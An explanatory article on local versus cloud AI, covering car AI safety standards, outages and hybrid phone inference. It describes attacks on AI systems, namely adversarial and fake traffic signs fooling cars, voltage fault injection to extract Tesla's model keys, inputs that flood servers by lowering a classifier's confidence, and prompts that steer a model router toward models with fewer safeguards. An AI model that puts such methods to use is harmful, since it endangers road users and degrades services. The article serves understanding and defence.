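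### When nothing is broken and the model is still wrong

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as when a camera model misses a pedestrian against a low sun. The carmaker looks for the conditions that trigger such errors, then improves the function or restricts when drivers can use it. The hardest task is finding dangerous situations that nobody has thought of.

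A newer document applies both standards to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for models that aren't good enough:

| Document | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A part or program malfunctions | A flipped bit deletes a detected pedestrian |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works, but not well enough | The model misses a pedestrian in low sun |
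| ISO/PAS 8800 | Either of these, in a part that uses AI | Both examples above, or a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures |

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the carmaker to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum error rate for models. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. The document also covers collecting data from cars on the road, retraining the model and approving it again.

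Testing alone can't supply that evidence. To be 95% confident that a dangerous error occurs less than once in 100 million hours, a carmaker would need about 300 million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would take more than eight years to reach that total, and a new version of the model could make the old evidence obsolete. So although ISO/PAS 8800 gives carmakers a sound way to organize their case, it can't guarantee that the model is safe. ISO published it as a specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and has listed it for revision since February 2026.

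### Altered signs and real cars

An attacker can also cause the model to make mistakes without breaking into the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Most later studies tested research models, so it was unclear whether their attacks worked on commercial cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They used hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign make the car fail to recognize it. They had no access to the cars' AI models, so they designed the stickers to fool two public sign detectors and relied on the cars making the same mistakes. Combining three published methods with the two detectors gave them six attacks for each sign a car could read. They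 drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Does the car store signs it has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies of these methods. Both worked on all three runs, but three runs are few. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time.

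The last column comes from another experiment. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign, because they store a sign and its location until they have passed it.

When a car remembers the signs it recognizes, hiding a sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose the car has n independent chances to recognize a sign as it approaches. If an attack hides the sign with probability h each time, it has to succeed every time, so its overall chance is hⁿ. If a fake sign fools the car with probability a each time, it has to succeed only once, so its overall chance is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time succeeds overall in 35% of cases, while a fake that works 10% of the time succeeds in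 65%. Successive camera frames resemble one another, so the real gap is smaller than the formulas suggest. When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for sign memory, the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks, reported as about 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less.

Sign memory doesn't fully explain the results on real cars. All six attacks on car 1 failed even though it has no such memory for stop signs. Car 2 has one and was the only car fooled. Much of the protection probably came from differences between the cars' models and the public detectors. The slow speed may also have helped. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so it has far more chances to recognize the sign.

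Newer research supports the concern about fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a model recognizes as a particular traffic sign. Such a pattern could be on a billboard or the back of a van, so an attacker wouldn't have to touch a real sign. They tested two commercial cars from leading brands with two types of sign, driving past ten times in each scenario. The cars detected the false sign in 97% of passes.

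The two studies used different cars and methods, so sign memory accounts for only part of the difference between 6.67% and 97%. Still, fake signs now look like the more practical attack. The harm depends on how the car responds. If the car only displays the sign on the dashboard, the driver can ignore it. Ma and colleagues also tested a simulated self-driving car, which made an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

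A carmaker could require several detections before the car accepts a sign. This would stop some fakes, but it would also make real signs easier to hide. Checking signs against a map is probably better, because a stop sign in the middle of a motorway is almost certainly false. But maps can be out of date, and a car that ignored every unexpected sign would miss the signs at roadworks.

### The voltage attack on Tesla's computer

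Someone who copies a car's model can test attacks on it directly, instead of developing them on a public detector and hoping they also work on the car. In December 2023, researchers from Technische Universität Berlin showed how to break into the computer that holds Tesla's model. They used fault injection, briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage during startup, while the boot code was comparing the hash of a certificate with a value stored permanently in the chip. This made the comparison give the wrong result, so the chip accepted the researchers' certificate and, with it, any software they signed.

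Researchers who hacked Tesla's Autopilot could extract any code and user data from the system, according to CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the abstract of their talk at a hacker congress. They also obtained the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* adds that they recovered a video the car's previous owner had deleted, with its GPS coordinates. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they needed the circuit board itself, which they bought from a scrap dealer, and tools costing a few hundred euros.

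Hardware 4 has the same weakness. Kühnapfel and colleagues, who include members of the Berlin team, found no new protection against the attack, although they had to remove more components from the board. They succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at about 33 attempts per second. They tested only one chip, so the rate may differ on others.

Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving models and decrypts them only inside secure NPU memory. But the decryption key passes through the memory of another processor on the chip, where Kühnapfel and colleagues could read it. They could not extract the chip's most basic keys, which stay inside the encryption hardware, and they recommend keeping keys there whenever possible.

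The attack requires removing the car's board, so it can't be used to take over a passing Tesla, and someone with that much access could already sabotage the car by cutting the brake lines. The main risks are to Tesla's trade secrets and to the privacy of people who sell or scrap their cars. The attack also has legitimate uses, such as recovering data after a crash or checking what the car records. The researchers expect such independent analysis to become harder, which would benefit Tesla but could hinder crash investigators.

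### Rules for updating a car

The United Nations has had rules on car security and software updates since 2021. They apply in the EU and many other countries, but not in the United States. The EU applied the security rules to new types of car from July 2022 and to existing types from July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the VCA, the UK's approval authority.

The first set of rules, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires carmakers to manage security risks from development until no car of that type is in use. They must monitor cars for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The rules list threats to consider, including fake updates, stolen keys and rollback. An altered road sign fits this list less well because the attacker never touches the car's software or network. However, carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk.

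Carmakers must deal with serious flaws within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires warnings within 24 hours, exempts cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules. The commitment to car owners lasts longer than the one to owners of cheap cameras, but it is less specific.

The second set of rules covers updates. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of UN Regulation 156, requires a car to be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or is interrupted. An update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. The carmaker has to prevent driving during installation if it could be unsafe. The carmaker also has to tell the user what an update is for and whether it succeeded, and record whether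 it affects any system that the authorities have approved. A new AI model for driving may therefore need fresh approval, unlike a new model for a phone app.

In the United States, carmakers must recall cars with safety defects, and they can fix some defects by sending a software update over the air. This is much faster than repairing each car in a garage, but an update may not fully fix the defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent them an update. Four months later, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

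### An update that cut the power

On 10 October 2025, owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids received a wireless update for Uconnect, the car's entertainment and information system. *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue* describes owners' reports of error messages and sudden losses of power while driving.

According to FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, after the update the module that connects the car to the outside world could fail to communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset, and if this happened on the road, the car lost drive power. The defect report from FCA US (2025) lists no advance warning for the driver.

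The company opened an investigation on 14 October and reported the defect to NHTSA three days later. The recall covered 24,238 cars, according to KTVU's *Chrysler recalls over 24,000 Jeeps due to possible loss of drive power* (2025). WardsAuto reports that the company made a temporary fix on its servers while it worked on a permanent one. The temporary fix helped to contain the fault through the same connection that had delivered it.

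The Jeep fault did not involve AI, but a new AI driving model reaches a car in the same way and could cause a similar failure. Restoring the old version automatically, as the UN rules allow, might not have helped. That protection is for updates that fail or stop partway, but the Jeep update appears to have installed normally and caused trouble later. Releasing it to a few hundred cars first would probably have exposed the fault, as long as the company waited for people to drive those cars before updating the rest.

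### The cameras inside

Many new cars also have a camera facing the driver. Hyperion 10 has four cameras inside the car, and a local model can use such pictures to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars sold there to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The system must work without continuously recording the driver or giving the data to third parties, which is a strong reason to process the pictures in the car.

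Driver monitoring partly compensates for the driving model's mistakes, because an attentive person may notice a stop sign that the model missed. But monitoring can fail when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, or when a person looks at the road while thinking about something else. Drivers may also switch off a system that warns them too often.

A voice assistant is less critical to safety than the driving model, but it handles text and speech from outside the car, so prompt injection could affect it as it does a phone's assistant. Regulation 155 lists entertainment apps as a possible route into a car's other systems. The assistant should therefore be unable to send commands to the steering or brakes, even if it runs on the same chip as the driving model.

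## What happens when the connection fails, and what leaves the device when it works?

When the connection fails, a model on the device can keep running, but the device may stop being useful if it also needs a server for login, current data or help from a person. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon left people unable to adjust their heated beds, and two months later a power cut stalled driverless taxis that carry their own driving computers. When the connection works, the data that leaves the device depends on the feature and on the maker, who can change what is sent after the sale. Apple and Google have built servers meant to keep even their own staff from reading requests, though users still have to trust the companies.

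Each kind of dependence needs a different remedy:

| What the device needs | Example in the skin app | What could keep it working offline |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A model on a server checks the photo | A model on the phone |
| Login | The app checks the user's account before it opens | A login that stays valid for some weeks |
| Data | The app looks up dermatologists nearby | A stored list, which may be out of date |
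| Human assistance | A dermatologist reviews doubtful photos | A cautious default, such as advice to see a doctor |

Moving the model onto the phone solves only the problem in the first row.

### One empty record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents servers to other companies, including many that make connected devices. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to the software that maintains its part of DNS, the internet's address directory. A program that was running late replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left no address for DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on, and from 11:48 pm Pacific time those services could not connect to it.

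Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. While the database was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's servers lost its registrations for many of them. It then tried to renew so many at once that the attempts expired before they finished.

Users reported that their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers stopped working during the Amazon cloud outage, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). The clearest case of unnecessary dependence on the cloud was Eight Sleep's Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools the sleeper. MacTrast (2025) quotes an owner whose Pod was stuck nine degrees above room temperature, and who learned from the company that it had no offline mode yet. The chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologized and promised to make the product outage-proof.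 According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), the company began sending out an "outage mode" on the Tuesday, the day after the outage ended. The Pod does not need a data centre to change its temperature, and the speed of the fix suggests that the company could have offered this mode from the start.

The same outage also shows that login can fail while the computers behind a service still work. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS database service, could not run queries in any region if they used AWS's central accounts, because Redshift looked up their user groups in the region that had failed. Customers whose accounts were stored in their own Redshift system were unaffected. A door lock that recognizes faces locally could have the same weakness if it had to check with a server that the owner's subscription was still valid.

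### Waymo's cars in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 electricity customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis drive using onboard computers, but many stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service until the next evening, Fortune (2025) reports.

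The company first said that the scale of the outage had kept some cars stopped longer than usual. Its fuller account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains why. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally ask for confirmation that this is the safest choice. With so many lights out at once, the requests backed up, and some cars waited too long for a reply.

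Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it doesn't say how many cars stalled, so there is no way to calculate a failure rate. Even if the rate was low, a single stalled car could block a fire engine.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars then need less help from people, but they rely more on data that might not reach them if a power cut also shuts down mobile phone masts. They still need a safe way to proceed, or to get out of the road, when neither data nor a person is available.

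### When the maker closes the servers

A device can also lose its cloud service permanently if its maker shuts down the servers. Belkin ended cloud service for many of its Wemo plugs, switches and other smart-home products on 31 January 2026 (9to5Google, *Belkin pulls the plug on Wemo smart home products*). Remote access, voice assistants and the Wemo app all stopped working with them. In The Irish Times' *Smart home becomes a harder sell* (2026), an owner describes products that would be next to useless even though nothing in them had broken.

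According to MacRumors' *Belkin Ending Support for Most Wemo Devices* (2025), products already connected to Apple's HomeKit would keep working without Belkin's servers, while people who used Alexa or Google Home would lose control of theirs. Whether a plug still worked would therefore depend on how its owner had set it up. These plugs have no AI model, but a camera with an excellent local model could become just as useless if its owner could see the alerts only through the maker's server.

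Bose handled a shutdown better in 2026. Before ending cloud service for its SoundTouch speakers, it provided a local interface that lets other software control them over the home network, as Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* describes. Such an interface is more reliable than a promise to keep an app working. The parent company of Neato, a defunct maker of robot vacuum cleaners, had said the app would work until 2028 but closed the server three years early, according to 9to5Mac's *Neato cloud shutdown*.

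Consumer Reports' *Your Smart Devices Don't Have to Die Young* counts hundreds of connected products that stopped working within a few years of purchase because their makers closed or withdrew support. A buyer can test at home whether a product depends on its maker's server by disconnecting the router from the internet and seeing what still works. A product that passes may still need the server later, for instance to set up a new phone.

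### How much availability a local model adds

Suppose the skin app's phone works 99.9% of the time, its network connection 99% and the developer's server 99.9%. If the model runs on the server, all three have to work at once:

A = 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.988

The app is then unavailable for 1.2% of the year, or about 105 hours. If the model runs on the phone, only the phone has to work, and the app is unavailable for about 9 hours. Most of the difference comes from the network, so a more reliable server would hardly help.

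Availability says nothing about whether the answers are right. Suppose the server's model is right 95% of the time and the smaller model on the phone 85%. A hybrid app uses the server when it can and the phone's model otherwise. It gives the right answer with probability

0.999 × (0.989 × 0.95 + 0.011 × 0.85) ≈ 0.948

where 0.989 is the chance that the network and the server both work.

| Design | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
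|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | 93.9% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Phone only | 84.9% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| Server, with the phone as fallback | 94.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |

The phone-only design almost always gives an answer, but it gives the fewest right ones. The fallback design answers just as often and gives the most right answers. It also gives slightly more wrong answers than the server-only design, because it answers when that design would show an error. For a medical app, an error message may be better than a wrong diagnosis. The app could tell the user that it has used the weaker model and offer to check the photo again later.

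Multiplying the three percentages assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that a network failure doesn't change the chance of a server failure. This assumption makes little difference when all the parts have to work. The app would still lose about 105 hours if the failures never overlapped, and about 88 if they overlapped as much as possible.

Independence matters far more for backups. With two servers that are each available 99% of the time, at least one is available 99.99% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but only 99% if they always fail together. AWS ran its address-updating program in three locations so that one failure would not stop it, but the outage began when two of those copies interacted.

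The calculation also assumes that requests are no harder during an outage than at other times. This was not true for Waymo, because the power cut caused the unusual junctions and the surge in requests at the same time. If the phone's model were right only 60% of the time during outages, the hybrid's yearly score would fall by 0.3 percentage points, but people using it during an outage would get wrong answers 40% of the time. An annual average also doesn't show how outages are spread over the year, since 105 hours could mean 17 minutes a day or more than four days in a row.

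### How phones choose between local and server models

Apple's phones use a local model if it can do the task and may otherwise send the request to Private Cloud Compute. Often the feature determines which model is used. In Apple's examples, a local model picks out important notifications and a server model creates pictures in Image Playground. A request for current information can also lead to a web search, which has its own privacy terms.

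A feature-based rule is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for how hard a particular request is. Other hybrid systems run the local model first and use the server only when the local model's confidence is low. A third approach starts both and sets a deadline. In *UniExit* (2026), a small computer runs the first half of an image model and uploads the intermediate result to the cloud. It then runs the second half too, and uses its own answer if the cloud's hasn't arrived in time. The local work uses energy even when the cloud answers promptly, but the device can still meet the deadline if the connection fails.

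The app could also choose where to process a request based on how private it is, keeping sensitive ones on the phone. *PRISM* (2025) warns that sorting prompts into just sensitive and harmless will sometimes misclassify them. For example, "Is this normal at 54?" looks harmless on its own, but an attached photo could make it sensitive. The paper proposes an intermediate route, in which the phone obscures private parts of the prompt, the server drafts a rough answer, and a small model on the phone completes it.

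*PAAC* (2026) describes a similar system that replaces private details with placeholders before anything leaves the device. A language model helps identify the details, but an ordinary pattern-matching program replaces them. An injected instruction can therefore mislead the model but can't make it write the private text into the request. In several tests with such instructions, the resulting leak rate was at most 0.2%. However, a request can identify someone without containing a name or number, for instance by describing a rare disease and a small town.

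### What users find out

iPhone users can export a report of the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, but they have to turn on logging in the privacy settings. heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that the report stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons. An empty report could mean that everything ran locally or that the logging didn't work, so it is weak evidence that requests stayed on the phone.

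The equivalent log on Google's Pixel phones is harder to find, and few people will open it. According to 9to5Google, the user first has to enable the developer options and then open a network log several menus down.

Makers can also change where data is processed after a device has been sold. Pixel Screenshots, which makes a user's saved screenshots searchable, used to process everything on the phone. In June 2026, an update changed the setting "Search your screenshots with on-device AI" to "Search your screenshots with AI" and explained that processing could happen on the device or in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel Screenshots no longer exclusively uses on-device AI* (2026). Google said this would help people get more from their screenshots but gave no details. The app can still process a screenshot offline. But a screenshot may show a bank balance or a private conversation,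 and someone who chose the app because it was entirely local would have to notice the new wording to learn that this had changed.

Google has moved other features onto the phone. In July 2026, it introduced a version of its Gemma 4 model that runs on the Pixel's AI chip and lets the Pixel 10 plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart-home devices offline, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026).

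### How Amazon ended local voice processing

Some Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let them process spoken commands without uploading the audio. Amazon removed it on 28 March 2025, telling users by email that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that rely on its cloud. The setting had worked only on three models, in the United States and in English, and Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature*.

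Speakers with the setting still enabled that day switched automatically to "Don't Save Recordings". Amazon now receives each recording and deletes it after processing. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) adds that these customers lost voice ID, which recognizes who is speaking. To get it back, they would have to let Amazon save their recordings.

According to Amazon's help page, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, even with the old setting on, the speaker uploaded audio for calls, messages, announcements, voice ID training and Alexa Guard, which listens for signs of trouble at home.

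Amazon's explanation is partly convincing. Umar Iqbal, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, agrees that smart speakers lack the computing power for large language models, but he criticizes the lack of transparency about what happens to recordings. These models' need for a server also doesn't explain why speakers that could already process simple commands locally had to stop doing so. More likely, Amazon decided that maintaining a separate system for so few customers wasn't worth the cost. For those customers, a product they already owned became less private, and they could only accept the change or stop using Alexa.

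### Private Cloud Compute and Google's version

A server has to decrypt a request before a model can process it. In an ordinary cloud service, an administrator might then be able to read the request, or a new version of the software might start recording it by mistake. Apple's 2024 system description, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets out a design meant to prevent both.

The phone obtains a short list of available servers. Each server must attest to the software it is running, and the phone accepts only software listed in a public log. The phone then encrypts the request so that only the servers it has accepted can read it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. It also carries a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user.

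The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server. Each restart also changes the keys that encrypt the server's storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable. Researchers can inspect the published software and look for ways around these protections.

Encrypting each request for only a few servers limits the damage if an attacker compromises one. If there are 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for ten, one compromised server can read at most about 1% of requests. The attacker also can't choose whose requests to read, because the system that selects the servers doesn't have the sender's identity.

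In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still controls the software and that its devices accept only versions it has approved. But the hardware now includes Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip, so users depend on more companies than before. To compensate, Apple records every Google Cloud machine in a log that nobody can secretly change, and for the most sensitive components it requires proof from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the earliest preview users did not have all of them.

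Apple may still record the approximate size of a request and its answer, which feature sent the request and how long it took. Apple says this data contains nothing from the request and isn't linked to the user's account.

Google announced its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025) says in *Private AI Compute* that some features need more computing power than a phone has. The first to use the system were Magic Cue, which suggests useful information during calls and chats, and the Recorder app, which can now summarize recordings in more languages. Like Apple's system, Google's checks the servers by attestation, encrypts the connection and hides the user's internet address.

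Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work, which did not cover the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers. The most notable flaws received low ratings. One might let an attacker work out who had sent requests by measuring when they passed through the relay. Google replied that the traffic of many users makes this difficult in practice.

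The audit's most important conclusion is that Google as an organization could get at user data, although a single dishonest employee should not be able to. An internal Google system called Borg Prime decides which servers are genuine, so the company could authorize a modified server that copies requests. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware could also build in a hidden way to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but it is far too slow for AI.

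Apple's phones, by contrast, check the servers against software that outsiders can inspect. At launch, Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves. Google called the audit a foundational step and promised more independent checks. Neither system helps when the connection fails, because a phone that loses its signal in a tunnel can't reach a private server either.

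### Pushing requests towards the server

A hybrid system that asks the server whenever its local model is unsure gives an attacker something to manipulate. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, attacked an image classifier that calculates the margin

m = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its two most likely labels. If m is below a fixed threshold, the device sends the picture to a larger model on a server. The attack uses the gradient method described earlier, but its aim is to bring p₁ and p₂ closer together, and the label doesn't have to change. With each pixel altered by at most 8 steps out of 255, the share of pictures sent to the server rose from 46.3% to 99.9%.

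This can slow the service for everyone, because waiting times rise steeply as a server approaches its limit. In a simple queue with random arrivals, the average wait is

W = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per second and μ is the number the server can handle. Using figures from the study, suppose that devices classify 50 pictures per second in total, that they normally send 46% of them to the server, and that the server can process 36.5 per second:

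| Attacker's share of all pictures | Pictures sent to the server per second | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 47 ms |
| 25% | 30 | 121 ms |
| 45% | 35 | 713 ms |

At 50%, the server reaches its limit. The total number of pictures stays the same, so a defence that counts only how often each customer uses the app would not detect the attack. When Gu and colleagues simulated a server close to its limit, the delay exceeded by only the slowest 1% of ordinary requests grew more than tenfold. They stress that this figure applies only to their set-up. The attacker also has to supply a large share of the traffic, which is unrealistic for a popular app but less so for a small service with little spare capacity. Gu and colleagues altered digital files and did not test whether the changes would still work when captured by a camera. A queue for human help would behave similarly, which may be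 why Waymo's staff could keep up in small outages but not in a large one.

One defence limits how many requests each user can send to the server and reserves some capacity for users who have logged in. When a request exceeds the limit, the device returns the answer it has already calculated locally. An attacker with many accounts can get around a per-user limit, so the developer can add a shared limit for all unidentified users. Once that shared limit is reached, however, honest unidentified users also get only the weaker on-device model's answer.

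Before today's hybrid phones, *A Panda?* (2020) estimated that similar inputs could make a device that shares a model with a server respond 1.5 to 5 times more slowly. Language models have added further targets, such as the program that chooses which model to use. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes prompts that manipulate this program. An attacker can make it choose an expensive model to raise costs, a weak one to lower quality, or one with fewer safeguards.

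If a phone protects privacy by answering locally whenever it can, an attack that lowers the local model's confidence also makes the phone send out more private data. In the skin app, the attacker would have to alter the user's own photos, so the danger is greater for apps that process pictures or messages from strangers. An attacker can also force a device to use its weaker local model simply by jamming the wireless signal. A security camera that relies on a server to recognize intruders should therefore treat a sudden loss of connection as suspicious.

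### Why keeping data on the device helps, and when it doesn't

The privacy case for local inference is that a company can't lose, misuse or hand over a photo it never received. An attacker who breaks into a server might copy a million people's photos at once, but would have to compromise a million phones if the photos were stored only there. Apple also argues that data stored only on users' devices offers no central point of attack.

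Amazon's record shows that recordings on a company's servers are at risk even if nobody hacks the servers. In 2023, the company agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. Its doorbell company, Ring, had to pay $5.8 million after an investigation found that employees and contractors had unrestricted access to customers' private videos, according to Jackson. Local processing would have prevented both problems, provided the devices didn't upload the recordings for another reason.

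The argument depends on the device being secure. *AVEC* (2025), a design for keeping queries to a remote model private, explicitly assumes that no malware or side channel compromises the user's device. Malware with full control of the phone can copy the skin photo whether or not the model is local. Isolated storage such as Google's AISeal protects some data even then, but not the data the assistant is currently using.

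A phone may hold more for an attacker to steal than a well-designed server does. Private Cloud Compute deletes a request as soon as it answers, while a phone can keep years of photos, messages and diagnoses. The skin app could reduce this risk by deleting each photo after the check, but then the user couldn't compare a mole with how it looked a year ago.
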